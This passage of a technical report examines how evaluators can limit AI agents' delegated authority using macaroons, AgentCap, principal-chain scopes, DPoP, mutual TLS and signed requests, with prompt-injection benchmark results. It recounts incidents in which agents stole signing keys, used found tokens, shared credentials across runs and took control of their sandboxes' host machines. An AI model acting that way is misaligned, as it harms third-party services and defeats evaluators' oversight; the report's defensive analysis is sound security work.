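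A delegation chain can be very hard to forge without showing that each hop grants no more authority than the one before it. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for tracing an agent's authority back to a human, signs each hop together with all the earlier ones, so that any later alteration causes verification to fail. However, none of the seven verification steps compares what one hop permits with what the next permits. Version 0.1 also makes every signature with the issuer's key, so the signatures don't independently prove that the agent named at each hop took part.

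### Narrowing a grant with macaroons

Attenuation means that authority can shrink but never grow as it passes along the chain. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a bearer token with this property built in. A macaroon contains a list of restrictions, called caveats, and any holder can add to the list without contacting the server that issued the token.

The construction uses HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short value. Nobody can compute the value without the key or recover the key from the value. The repository picks a secret root key, K, and a random public identifier, id, and computes the first signature from them. Adding a caveat produces a new signature, computed from the caveat with the previous signature as the key.

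| Holder | Caveats | Signature in the holder's macaroon |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | None | s₀ = HMAC(K, id) |
| Coordinating agent | package = libfoo | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "package = libfoo") |
| Subagent | package = libfoo, operation = read | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read") |

Each holder receives the identifier, the caveats so far and the latest signature, but not the earlier ones. When the subagent makes a request, the repository uses the identifier to find K, recomputes the signatures in order, and compares the last one with s₂. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

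The subagent can narrow its grant further, for example to version 2.1, by computing s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "version = 2.1") and adding the caveat to the list. It cannot remove "operation = read", because a macaroon without that caveat needs the signature s₁, and computing s₁ from s₂ would mean reversing HMAC. Adding "operation = write" would not grant write access, because all the caveats must hold at once and no request is both a read and a write.

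Macaroons meet the narrowing condition very well, but narrowing is optional. A careless coordinating agent can pass on its own macaroon unchanged, which gives the subagent write access to libfoo. Two agents that share files can also share their macaroons, so the subagent can use whichever is broader. The signatures show that whoever added each caveat had the previous signature, but not who that was. The basic design also does not stop a holder from delegating without permission.

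Caveats also restrict only what their author thought of. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a read-only storage service that later adds a delete operation. Older macaroons may have no caveat about operations, since reading was the only one, and would then permit deletion too. The researchers suggest that the service refuse deletions unless a newer macaroon explicitly allows them.

Only the repository can verify its macaroons, because verification needs the root key and anyone with that key can forge new ones. A version based on public-key signatures would let others verify them, but it would be slower. On the researchers' server, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature took 458. Either delay is negligible for an agent that spends seconds choosing each action, so HMAC's speed advantage matters less here than it did for the busy web services that macaroons were designed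 for.

### AgentCap's check at every hop

With macaroons, each agent decides how much authority to pass on. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that moves more of that decision into software outside the agents. An agent proposes each tool call with a declared purpose, and a policy engine decides whether to issue a signed token for it. A separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call. In the paper's banking example, a typical token permits one payment and lasts 30 seconds.

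The engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold. Three of these are that the policy must allow the declared purpose, the agent must already hold tokens for any prerequisite steps, and sensitive arguments must come from a trusted source. For example, the engine does not issue a token for a payment if the recipient appears only in a document the agent has read.

An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session if the policy has a rule for those two types of agent. The child token's call budget and expiry time cannot exceed the parent's, and it must allow fewer further delegations than the parent does. Its action and resource must be the same as the parent's, so they can be narrowed only when the engine issues the original token. For example, a coordinating agent with a token to read every package could not give a subagent a token to read only libfoo, though a macaroon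 would allow this.

Each time a subagent presents a delegated token, AgentCap rechecks the whole chain, working back from that token to the original. At each hop it verifies the delegator's signature, compares the grant with a record of the parent's limits, and checks for revocation. Finally, it verifies the original token against the policy engine's key.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap against 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent. Both benchmarks use planted text to try to make an agent misuse its tools.

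| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% |

AgentCap also blocked some legitimate work. Without an attack, it lowered agents' task completion rates by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Each figure comes from a single run. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o used arguments that the policy did not protect. Others aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent.

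These results are good evidence for AgentCap's defence against planted text, but they provide little evidence about delegation. Smaller controlled scenarios tested delegation directly, and AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. The researchers designed those attempts themselves, so the rejections are better evidence that the rules work as intended than that the rules are complete.

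Verification is fast. A chain of three levels took a median of 151 microseconds.

AgentCap's guarantees assume that attackers cannot forge signatures or bypass the gateway, and that whoever writes the policy labels trusted sources correctly. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents stole signing keys, and the theft of AgentCap's key would be just as damaging. AgentCap does not yet cover delegation between agents and tool servers run by different organisations, where a receiver knows least about who is asking.

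AgentCap can also restrict an agent when its behaviour looks suspicious. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refusal or abnormal result multiplies the score by 0.7. After two of these the agent loses the right to write, and after three it loses all its rights. Each normal result closes only 1% of the gap to a perfect score. The banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments, so an agent refused once at the start would need about 79 normal results before it could make one. That may suit a bank, but in an evaluation a single honest mistake could cause the run to fail.

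### When two permitted actions do harm together

A series of requests can produce a result nobody permitted even when each request has a valid chain of delegation. Suppose a user lets an agent read confidential documents and send email. An attacker plants instructions for the agent to read a contract and email it to a stranger. The agent is allowed to do both, so a receiver that checks each request separately has no reason to refuse either.

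AgentCap deals with this by refusing to issue a token that would complete a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds. Muruaga makes the problem central to a design called the Agentic Principal Chain, which keeps a history of the session outside the agents. A scope in this design consists of permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D, and prohibited combinations X. At each hop, the system combines the delegator's scope with the scope that belongs to the recipient's role:

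S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The recipient gets only the resources, actions and data that both the delegating agent's scope and the recipient's role allow, and inherits every prohibition from either. If the coordinating agent may read and write libfoo, and the role of downloader allows reading any package, a subagent in that role may read libfoo but not write to it. The system computes the resulting scope, so the coordinating agent does not have to remember to narrow it.

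Budgets also pass down the chain. They cap, for example, the number of further delegations, the number of irreversible effects and the total potential damage. Whatever its delegators have already used counts against a subagent's budget. Muruaga proves that the potential damage from a compromised agent cannot grow from one hop to the next, though it can stay the same if the roles are as broad as the original grant.

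Before each action, the system makes six checks:

- the agent has a verified identity in the chain;
- the action is within its scope and budget, and does not complete a prohibited combination;
- the action belongs to this task and session;
- a person has approved it, if its likely impact is high;
- the system can record the action;
- the action fits the purpose declared at the start.

In the email example, the system prohibits the pair "read" and "send externally", so once the agent has read the contract it can no longer email outsiders. An attacker might try to get round this by having the agent copy the contract to another file and send that through an internal channel. The system can also prohibit longer sequences, and it caught this one in Muruaga's test.

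In one test on AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, so the test did not depend on a model falling for the attack. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, the success rate of attacks that send data out fell from between 75% and 100% to zero. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that destroy data, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for those that manipulate records. Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was of the same type as one the task needed, and in the other four, the policy did not prohibit reading followed by deleting.

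The protection depends heavily on that list of prohibitions. On InjecAgent, the complete list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but removing a single pair let 39.9% of them through. Direct attacks that needed only one permitted action succeeded 60.4% of the time even with the complete list. This rate is not comparable with AgentCap's much lower one, because Muruaga's test assumes every attack has already persuaded the model.

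The checks took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases on an idle laptop-class processor, but they reduced the share of tasks that agents completed. That share fell by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person approving high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could approve them. The design also behaved as expected in 99 delegation scenarios of two to eight hops, 76 of which it was meant to refuse. As with AgentCap, the system's developer wrote the scenarios.

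The most important gap for evaluations is that the history covers only one session. Muruaga's system allows an agent to read a document in one session and send it in another. OpenAI's agents exchanged files and credentials between runs through a shared message board, so one agent could easily have read a document and another sent it. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to track combinations of actions across the whole group of runs.

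A limit on quantity raises a similar problem. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent authorised to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents, each permitted to buy one. Each grant is within the original limit, but together they allow two purchases. A rule that no child may have a larger budget than its parent does not prevent this by itself. The purchasing agents need a shared record in which one reserves the item before buying it, so that the other can see the limit has been reached.

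### A found token with nothing wrong in it

Suppose an agent finds a token that a stranger has left in a public file, as OpenAI's agents often did. The service issued it to the stranger, who was entitled to the access. The signature is genuine, the token has not expired and nobody has revoked it. If it contains a chain of delegation, each link may be properly signed and grant no more access than the one before it.

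The chain is valid, but it ends with the stranger. The agent would have authority only if the stranger had granted it, directly or through somebody else, and the stranger did not. The receiver verifies the chain recorded in the token but does not check for this further grant.

With a macaroon, the agent could make the delegation look even more legitimate. It could add a caveat limiting the macaroon to reading one file, then pass the result to a subagent. The subagent's macaroon would verify and grant only that narrow authority, but it would still derive from a token that the agent had no right to use.

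A local policy check doesn't supply the missing grant either. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) similarly notes that, in its own system, a proof that an agent satisfies the receiver's policy does not establish that another agent had delegated the authority to it.

One way the receiver could detect a problem is to require the sender to prove that it holds a key belonging to the last recipient named in the chain. NostrAgent, for example, ties each hop to a particular recipient's key, so someone who finds a token but lacks the key could not continue the chain.

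A service could also require any agent to present a token whose act claim names it as the current actor. That helps with agents that identify themselves, but an agent using a stranger's token can pass as the stranger. A missing act claim is weak evidence of this, because people using their own tokens have no reason to include one.

Another possibility is to ask the owner. A macaroon can carry a third-party caveat, which makes it useless without a fresh confirmation from a named service. The owner could name a service that requires a login before it confirms. Someone who found the macaroon could then use it only if they had also found the login. This works only if the owner added the caveat before losing the token.

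The five libfoo requests show how much the sender's identity matters. In this comparison, the macaroon and the AgentCap token each limit a subagent in run 17 to reading libfoo 2.1 for 15 minutes.

| Request | With the macaroon | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Download libfoo 2.1 | Accepted | Accepted |
| 2. Write a file to the repository | Refused | Refused |
| 3. Read another company's data with a found token | Accepted if the found token still works | Blocked only if the agent has no route around the gateway |
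| 4. Repeat the download from another run | Accepted for up to 15 minutes | Refused, because the token belongs to another agent and session |
| 5. Download libfoo 2.1 to extract a forbidden answer | Accepted | Accepted |

For Request 3, AgentCap protects by controlling the agent's connections. The other company's server does not use AgentCap and would accept the found token if the request reached it. For Request 5, the purpose that the agent declares to AgentCap is no more reliable than one written into a token.

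### Revoking authority that agents have passed on

If the evaluator stops the coordinating agent halfway through the task, the subagent should lose its authority too. A receiver that checks tokens offline cannot detect that the authority has been revoked. HDP's verification, for example, needs only the issuer's 32-byte public key, the current session's identifier and the time, and revoking a grant does not change any of these.

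A live check can detect revocation but takes longer. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) think the delay is usually worth accepting and compare three ways to limit it.

| Method | How revocation takes effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that last about five minutes | The agent cannot renew its token | A revoked grant works until the token expires |
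| Checking every parent in the chain | The receiver finds the revoked grant and refuses | The delay grows with the length of the chain |
| A cryptographic accumulator, a short published value that represents all valid tokens | The revoked token no longer matches the published value | The cryptography is complex to manage |

If each live check took 50 milliseconds over the network, checking a chain of three grants would add 150 milliseconds, about a thousand times as long as AgentCap's measured verification. That delay would be a serious burden for a service handling thousands of requests a second, but hardly anyone would notice it when an agent downloads one package.

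Short token lifetimes are simpler, and *AIP* (2026), a protocol for delegation between agents, relies on them entirely. Its tokens last less than an hour, and its first version has no way to revoke them earlier. Even a five-minute token would not have expired before the PocketOS deletion finished.

Third-party caveats are a reasonable compromise for evaluations. The evaluator could require a fresh confirmation, valid for perhaps a minute, that run 17 is still authorised. The agent would fetch the confirmation and send it with its request, and the repository could verify both without contacting anyone. To end the run, the evaluator would only have to stop issuing confirmations. One confirmation can also cover many macaroons, so dozens of subagents in a run could share it.

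Sometimes an evaluator has reason to limit an agent before deciding whether to revoke its authority. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use. A security alert about the coordinating agent could then suspend its subagents' permission to write while leaving their tokens valid. If the alert turned out to be false, the evaluator could restore that permission without rebuilding the delegation chain.

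Revocation also comes too late for some actions. Zhou and Zhang note that it can block future reads but cannot recall information an agent has already sent, and that withdrawing an agent's credential does not cancel a request the service has already received. If the connection fails before the service replies, the evaluator may not know whether the action took place and has to check with the service before letting another agent try again.

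## Tokens that only their intended holder can use

An agent that finds someone else's bearer token can use it because the receiver requires nothing else. A copied sender-constrained token is useless by itself because the sender must also prove that it holds a particular key. The issuer records a fingerprint of that key in the token, and the receiver checks the sender's proof against the fingerprint.

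Copies of a token can come from many places besides public files. A client sends its token to every server it calls, so a dishonest server can try the token on other servers. An audience restriction prevents this if those other servers check it. But Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) write in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* that many deployments have found audience restrictions too cumbersome, and they consider binding tokens to keys more robust. WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) lists browser extensions, careless log entries and network proxies as other places where tokens leak.

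OAuth has two standard ways to bind a token to a key. The client proves that it holds the key either when it sets up the connection or in each request.

### Tying a token to a certificate

Browsers use Transport Layer Security (TLS) to open encrypted connections to websites. The site presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the client does the same. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (the IETF's RFC 8705), by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, uses mutual TLS to restrict a token to the client it was issued to. For the libfoo download, this would work as follows.

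1. The client for run 17 opens a mutual TLS connection to the evaluator's authorisation server and requests a token.
2. The authorisation server computes a hash of the client's certificate, a short value that in practice no other certificate shares. It writes the hash into a claim called cnf, for "confirmation".
3. The client opens a mutual TLS connection to the package repository with the same certificate, and sends the token.
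4. The repository hashes the certificate from the connection and compares the result with the hash in the token. If they differ, it must refuse the request.

The repository doesn't have to trust the certificate's issuer. A client can even make its own certificate, because the certificate only has to show that the client presenting the token is the one that obtained it.

Putting the proof in the connection gives strong protection but can be awkward to run. The repository has to ask for a certificate before it sees the token, and web browsers tend to respond by showing users an intrusive window for selecting one. Many large services also end the encrypted connection at a separate machine that distributes traffic. That machine has to pass the certificate's details securely to the application, and RFC 8705 doesn't specify how. When a client renews its certificate, every token tied to the old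 one stops working.

### Signing a proof for each request

DPoP, which the IETF published as RFC 9449, works over ordinary encrypted connections. The client creates a private key k and a public key K. When it requests a token, it includes a short proof signed with k. The authorisation server then writes a hash of the public key, called a thumbprint, into the token's cnf claim:

jkt = SHA-256(K)

SHA-256 is a hash function, and the standard specifies how to write out K before hashing it. The libfoo token keeps all its other claims. The client has to sign a new proof each time it uses the token. For the download, the proof might contain these fields.

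| Field | Name | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | jwk | Run 17's public key, K |
| Method | htm | GET, the web's usual command for reading |
| Address | htu | The repository's address for libfoo 2.1 |
| Time | iat | 12:00:05 today |
| Unique identifier | jti | A long random value |
| Token hash | ath | SHA-256 of the token |
| Server nonce | nonce | An unpredictable value that the repository recently supplied, if it uses them |

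Fett and colleagues list 12 checks for the receiver, which may make them in any order. The repository would make them as follows, in the listed order and with some combined.

1. It confirms that the request has no more than one proof, and that the proof is well formed.
2. It confirms that all the required fields are there and that the proof has the right type. Otherwise the sender could substitute something the client had signed for another purpose.
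3. It confirms that the signature uses an acceptable public-key method.
4. It verifies the signature with the public key in the proof, and confirms that the client has not included its private key by mistake.
5. It compares the method and address with those of the actual request.
6. If it has given the client a nonce, it checks that the proof contains it.
7. It checks that the client made the proof recently, preferably within seconds or minutes.
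8. It hashes the token and compares the result with the token hash in the proof. Finally, it hashes the public key and compares the result with the thumbprint in the token.

Verifying the signature proves very little by itself, since anybody can create a pair of keys and sign a proof with them. Comparing the key with the thumbprint excludes a stranger, whose key will not match. The token hash prevents someone from reusing a proof made for one token with another token that uses the same key.

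Even with a valid proof, the token must pass all the ordinary checks on its issuer, audience, expiry and scope before access is granted.

### What the proof does not cover

A DPoP proof covers a request's method and its address up to the query string (the part after the question mark), but not the body or most of the headers. If the repository puts the package name in the path of its download address, the proof covers the name. If the name is in the query string, a proof for downloading libfoo would also fit a request for any other package at the same address.

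This matters if somebody intercepts a token and a fresh proof, because they could change the query string or the body before sending both again. The encrypted connection normally prevents this. Run 17's client is unaffected because it can sign a new proof for any request. Fett and colleagues left these parts out deliberately, because two programs may write the same web request slightly differently and a signature over all of it can easily fail. Signing the whole request closes the gap but requires handling those differences.

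A receiver can also record each proof's unique identifier and reject any proof that repeats one. Fett and colleagues consider this very strong protection against reuse, but it may be impractical for a service that runs on many machines with no shared record.

The holder of the key can weaken the scheme by signing proofs in advance. The standard's example is a bank employee who prepares future-dated proofs on a bank computer and copies them to another machine to get around the bank's audit controls. Similarly, the agent in run 17 could sign a hundred future-dated proofs at noon and give them to another run, along with its token. Each proof includes the token's hash, so all of them stop working when the token expires, but the coarse libfoo token lasts until 18:00.

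Server nonces prevent this, because run 17 cannot include a value at noon that the repository will not generate until three o'clock. Nonces add little overhead, since the repository can send the next one with each reply. The standard makes them optional, but an evaluator who wants to keep runs separate should probably require them.

### The copied token and the unpermitted write

Suppose the evaluator issues the coarse libfoo token, which allows writing, and binds it to a key that only run 17 holds.

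| Request | Does the sender control the right key? | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Write a file to the repository | Yes | Accepts |
| 3. Read another company's data with a found token | No | Refuses, if that company bound the token to a key and its server checks |
| 4. Repeat the download from another run | No, unless run 17 helps | Refuses |

In Request 2, run 17 signs a proof whose method field contains the write command. The repository finds that this matches the request and accepts it. Every field in the proof is accurate, but nobody gave permission to write. A token with a narrower scope would block the write.

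For Request 3, only the company that issued the found token could have bound it to a key.

Sender-constrained tokens help most with request 4. The second run has the token but not k, so it cannot produce a proof that matches the thumbprint. If each run has its own key, an entry in the repository's log naming run 17 is good evidence that run 17 sent the request or helped someone else send it.

Agents that cooperate may give each other that help. The standard's designers were mainly concerned with theft, in which the legitimate client wants to keep its token to itself. OpenAI's agents, however, gave credentials away on their message board. If run 17 can read its private key, it can post the key with the token, and any other run can then sign valid proofs. If it can't read the key but can still ask for signatures, it can sign proofs for other runs on request.

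Giving each workload its own key would also have helped OpenAI tell its agents apart. Binding the shared Artifactory credential to one key and giving every workload a copy of that key would have changed nothing.

### Whether the exposed Hugging Face tokens would have worked

The 14 Hugging Face tokens that an agent found in a public dataset belonged to users of the site. According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, a user can create a token with a read role, a write role or a fine-grained role limited to particular resources. Programs send the token as a bearer token or in place of a password. None of the roles requires the program to hold a key as well, and Hugging Face warns that anyone with a leaked token can read or write the owner's private repositories until the owner replaces the token.

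If Hugging Face had bound the 14 tokens to keys, and every Hugging Face server that accepts the tokens had checked the binding, the agent could not have used them without the matching private keys. Fett and colleagues expect that a server that does not support DPoP would ignore the thumbprint and accept a bound token as an ordinary bearer token. The binding would also have failed to protect the tokens if their owners had published the private keys with them, which is easy to do by accident if a program saves both in the same folder.

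The six tokens that agents used in May would have been equally useless under the same conditions. It is less clear that the July break-in would have failed. Sender-constrained tokens would have removed the agents' easiest way to upload datasets and protected 14 people's accounts, but the agents might eventually have opened their own accounts, as Mythos 5 did at PyPI.

Binding a token to a key restricts its use to whoever first received it, even if they should not have received it. It therefore may not protect the user's account at Organization 1, for which agents found the login. If a service issues a sender-constrained token to anyone who logs in with the right password, an agent with the password can create its own key, get a token bound to that key, and prove that it is the token's holder. The same applies to the year-long tokens that Artifactory gave to anonymous callers, who could also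 have supplied their own keys.

Hugging Face also offers simpler ways to limit the harm from exposed tokens. Automated build systems can use its Trusted Publishers feature to get a short-lived token at the start of each run, so developers don't need to store a long-lived one. Logging in through a browser now gives the company's command-line tool a token that expires but is renewed automatically while in use, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*.

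Anyone who finds somebody else's token, even without rights over the account, can also send it to a Hugging Face address that cancels it immediately and emails the owner. An agent that finds an exposed token could therefore have it cancelled instead of using it to log in, though an evaluator would have to permit that request too.

After the intrusion, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens. Replacing a token makes old copies useless, but anyone who finds a new token of the same kind can use it just as easily.

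### When an agent controls the machine or the issuer's key

Agents also took credentials from inside Hugging Face's systems, where they were running their own commands on production machines. If a program on such a machine keeps its private key in a file or in memory, an agent with full control of the machine can copy the key as easily as the token.

Some hardware can sign with a private key without revealing it. Fett and colleagues point out that an intruder can still use the key without copying it. While the machine is online, the intruder can make the hardware sign new proofs and use them there or on another device.

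Such hardware could still have slowed the agents down. OpenAI reports that one agent running on GPT-5.6 took a stolen production credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. If the credential had required a key that could not leave Hugging Face's machine, the agent would have needed help from another agent that controlled that machine. They could probably have arranged this, because agents had already set up a channel to send commands to machines they had compromised. But every request would then have depended on a machine that Hugging Face could disconnect.

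No protection for the client's key helps against somebody who has the issuer's signing key. Suppose an agent has stolen the private key s with which the issuer signs tokens, as agents did at both Hugging Face and OpenAI. The agent creates its own pair of keys, a and A, and makes:

token = Sign(s, claims of the agent's choice, jkt = SHA-256(A))

proof = Sign(a, method, address, time, identifier, SHA-256(token))

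The receiver successfully verifies the token with the issuer's public key and the proof with A, and the thumbprint matches. The agent doesn't need any legitimate client's key, because the token it wrote names the agent's own key. Mutual TLS fails in the same way, since the agent can put the hash of its own certificate in the token.

Issuers therefore need to protect their signing keys even more carefully than clients protect theirs. Keeping the key in hardware that does not allow it to be extracted would at least have prevented the forgery of 19 July, which relied on key material left in a cache.

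### Where to keep the key

An evaluator has to decide how much control the agent should have over its own private key. The four main options protect against different threats.

| Where the key is | Can the agent copy it? | Can the agent use it? |
|---|---|---|
| A file in the sandbox | Yes | Yes, for any request |
| Security hardware that the sandbox can call | No | Yes, while it can reach the hardware |
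| A signing service on the host, outside the sandbox | Only if it takes over the host | Only for requests that the service agrees to sign |
| A workload identity system such as SPIFFE | Usually, because the program receives the key | Until the certificate expires |

A token can be tied to a key stored in a file in the agent's sandbox. If the token ends up in a log or a dishonest receiver keeps a copy, nobody else can use it without the key. But the agent can give the key away, so storing it in the sandbox does little to keep cooperating runs apart.

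Security hardware prevents the agent from handing over the key. If the repository also requires nonces, the agent can no longer make requests once the evaluator shuts down the sandbox.

A signing service on the host can enforce some of the task limits by refusing to sign proofs for writes or for addresses outside those limits. This makes it similar to a credential broker, which holds the token as well as the key.

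The host's safety depends on how well the sandbox contains the agent. OpenAI reports that on 9 July two of its agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine running their sandboxes. They could have read any key stored there. The evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping the key in hardware that only the host can call. An agent that took over the host could still sign anything, but it could not copy the key or post it for others.

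Workload identity systems can give thousands of programs their own keys without a person handing them out. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for this. An identity server checks details such as which machine a program is on and which account it runs under, then issues a short-lived certificate that names the program. Software on the machine renews the certificate automatically, so nobody has to save a long-lived secret in a file. The program can use the certificate for mutual TLS, and an authorisation server can bind tokens to it.

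This would suit evaluations with many runs, as long as the identity server can tell the runs apart. If two runs use the same software under the same account, they may get the same identity, and the receiver will again treat them as one client. The certificates are also short-lived, so the client has to renew them often. Under RFC 8705, a token stops working when the client renews its certificate, so the client has to get a new token each time.

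SPIFFE can also issue identities as signed tokens, which work as bearer tokens. PyPI describes the risk in a similar arrangement, where a build system presents an identity token to get permission to publish a package. These identity tokens expire quickly, but until they do, anyone who intercepts one can use it to generate publishing tokens. An evaluator who chooses workload identity to stop copying should therefore use SPIFFE's certificates rather than its tokens.

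The key identifies only whoever can use it, wherever it is kept. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Binding Agent ID* that a key does not show who is operating an agent or what code the agent is running. Their system checks the operator's biometric data and has the agent produce a cryptographic proof that it is running the registered program. The proof would reveal that somebody had replaced the agent with different software. The system would not help with Request 2, because an agent can write a file without permission while running the program its evaluator registered.

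### Adoption and its obstacles

RFC 8705 has been available since 2020 and RFC 9449 since 2023, yet bearer tokens remain common. In an April 2026 article, WorkOS, which sells login software to developers, was still explaining DPoP to engineers as a remedy for token theft, and its subtitle used the phrase "a non-event" for what theft would become. That description is fair if only the token leaks, but too optimistic if an agent controls the machine where the key is.

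Companies would need to give each agent its own identity before they could give it a separate key, but they often don't. A VentureBeat survey of 107 enterprises, summarised in openmatter's *Industry Updates*, found that only 32% gave every agent its own identity with limited access, while 69% let at least some agents share credentials. The sample is small and the survey did not cover sender-constrained tokens, so it gives only a rough idea of how much companies would have to change.

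People sometimes share tokens deliberately. Hugging Face's guide to access tokens recommends fine-grained tokens for production partly because members of an organisation can share them without affecting the owner's account. If these tokens were sender-constrained, each member would need their own, because sharing one would mean sharing its key too, which would defeat the purpose of the constraint.

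The tools that agents use are another obstacle. Git, the standard program for tracking changes to files, accepts a Hugging Face token in place of a password, which is fixed text that a user can paste into almost any program. A DPoP client has to sign something new for every request, so each tool an agent runs would need to support this or send its requests through another program that does.

A client that loses its network connection should sign a new proof before it retries a request, even one that only reads a file. Fett and colleagues note that clients with frequent network errors may have difficulty with servers that enforce nonces strictly. An agent may also be slow to work out that the repository refused a request only because the nonce was out of date, so the client software should handle these refusals itself.

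Services can introduce DPoP gradually, because servers that do not support it will usually accept a bound token as a bearer token. Until every server has been updated, however, someone with a stolen bound token can look for one that has not. A server that supports both bound and bearer tokens must refuse a bound token that arrives without a proof, or the thief could leave the proof out.

Client software can lose this protection without anyone noticing. Under RFC 8705, if a client that normally uses certificate-bound tokens requests one over an ordinary connection, the authorisation server may return an error or issue an unbound token. With DPoP, the server's reply includes the token type, and a client that depends on the protection must discard a bearer token. Before the run starts, an evaluator should check that the token is bound, for example by trying to use a copy of it without the key.

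A service that cannot update all its receivers can start with refresh tokens. DPoP lets the authorisation server bind only the refresh token to a key and keep issuing ordinary access tokens, so only that server has to check proofs. Somebody who copied both tokens could use the access token until it expired, perhaps for an hour, but could not renew it. This might suit Hugging Face, whose command-line tool already renews its tokens automatically, though it would not protect the long-lived tokens that users create by hand.

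## Binding a credential to a single request

Even a narrow token held by the right agent can authorise many different requests. Run 17 could use the libfoo token to download the package a thousand times in 15 minutes. A write token allows a wider range of requests. If the evaluator also gave run 17 a token for writing to the repository's reports folder so that it could upload a test report, the agent could upload that report, a different one or stolen data, and the repository would accept any of them.

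Request binding ties a credential or proof to the details of one request, so that it cannot be used for another. In this report, that means fixing six details.

| Detail | What the agent could do if it were left open |
|---|---|
| Operation | Delete a report instead of adding one |
| Target | Overwrite another run's report |
| Content | Upload something other than the approved report |
| Task identifier | Use permission from one exercise in another |
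| Time | Upload the report after the exercise has ended |
| Number of uses | Repeat the upload ten thousand times |

A DPoP proof fixes the operation, the time and most of the address, but not the content.

### Signing the whole request

*RFC 9421*, by Backman, Richer and Sporny, defines a way to sign chosen parts of a web request. The signature stays with the request until it reaches the application. An encrypted connection also protects a request from changes, but only as far as the machine where the service ends that connection.

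Suppose the repository expects each download request to have a short body naming the package and version:

```
{"package":"libfoo","version":"2.1"}
```

Run 17's client hashes the body and puts the result in a header called Content-Digest. It then writes a text called the signature base, with one line for each part it will sign.

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": packages.example
"@path": /downloads
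"@query": ?
"content-digest": sha-256=:HASH-OF-BODY:
"authorization": Bearer TOKEN
"task-id": libfoo-17
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "@query"
  "content-digest" "authorization" "task-id");created=1796472005;
  expires=1796472065;nonce="RANDOM-VALUE";keyid="run-17"
```

The authority is the server's name, and the path and query are the rest of the address. The evaluator has added a header to hold the task identifier, since a signature can cover any header. The last entry lists the signed parts and gives the signature a lifetime of one minute. The client signs the whole text, base, with its private key k to produce s = Sign(k, base), and sends s with the request.

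The repository rebuilds the signature base from the request that arrives. It would check the request roughly as follows.

1. It confirms that the list of signed parts includes everything it requires. Without this step, a signature over the method alone would pass.
2. It finds run 17's public key K and confirms that it trusts this key for downloads.
3. It rebuilds the signature base and runs Verify(K, base, s).
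4. It hashes the body and compares the result with the Content-Digest header.
5. It checks the times, and confirms that it has not seen the nonce before.

If somebody changes one letter of "/downloads", the repository rebuilds a different signature base and verification fails. If somebody changes "2.1" to "2.2" in the body, the signature base stays the same, so the signature still verifies, but the body's hash no longer matches the header. Correcting the header as well would change the signature base, and verification would fail. The repository therefore needs to check both the signature and the hash, because without the hash check it would accept any body.

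"HTTP Message Signatures" (Backman et al.) lets each application decide which parts of a request its clients must sign, so two services can follow the standard and protect very different things. Its rules for building the signature base keep a signature valid after some harmless changes, such as a gateway reordering the headers.

### Whose signature gives permission

Run 17's signature proves that somebody with run 17's key asked for this download. Like a DPoP proof, it doesn't prove that anyone permitted the request. The signature is still useful afterwards because it rules out that somebody altered the request in transit.

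Permission has to come from someone entitled to give it. RFC 9421 allows a request to carry more than one signature, so the evaluator could run an approval service that checks each request against the task limits and adds its own signature over the same parts of the request. The repository would then require both run 17's signature, to show who is asking, and the approval service's, to show that the evaluator agreed to this exact request.

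*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval to protect an action. Someone who has compromised the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that the system carries out. European rules already require something similar for remote payments. The authorisation code must be linked to the amount and the payee, and becomes invalid if either changes.

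Many agent products fall short of this. The researchers audited ten software environments that run agents and found that none produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. They could measure whether an action could be changed between approval and execution in eight of the environments, and in four of those it could.

The ASU system uses a gateway that the agent cannot reach. The gateway turns each proposed action into a standard description and shows the user a card generated from it. The user's phone signs a hash of the description, and the gateway carries out only the action in its stored description. In 27,108 scripted trials and 609 pairings of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, ASU stopped attempts to substitute another action or reuse an approval. These attempts always succeeded when the approval was not tied to a particular action.

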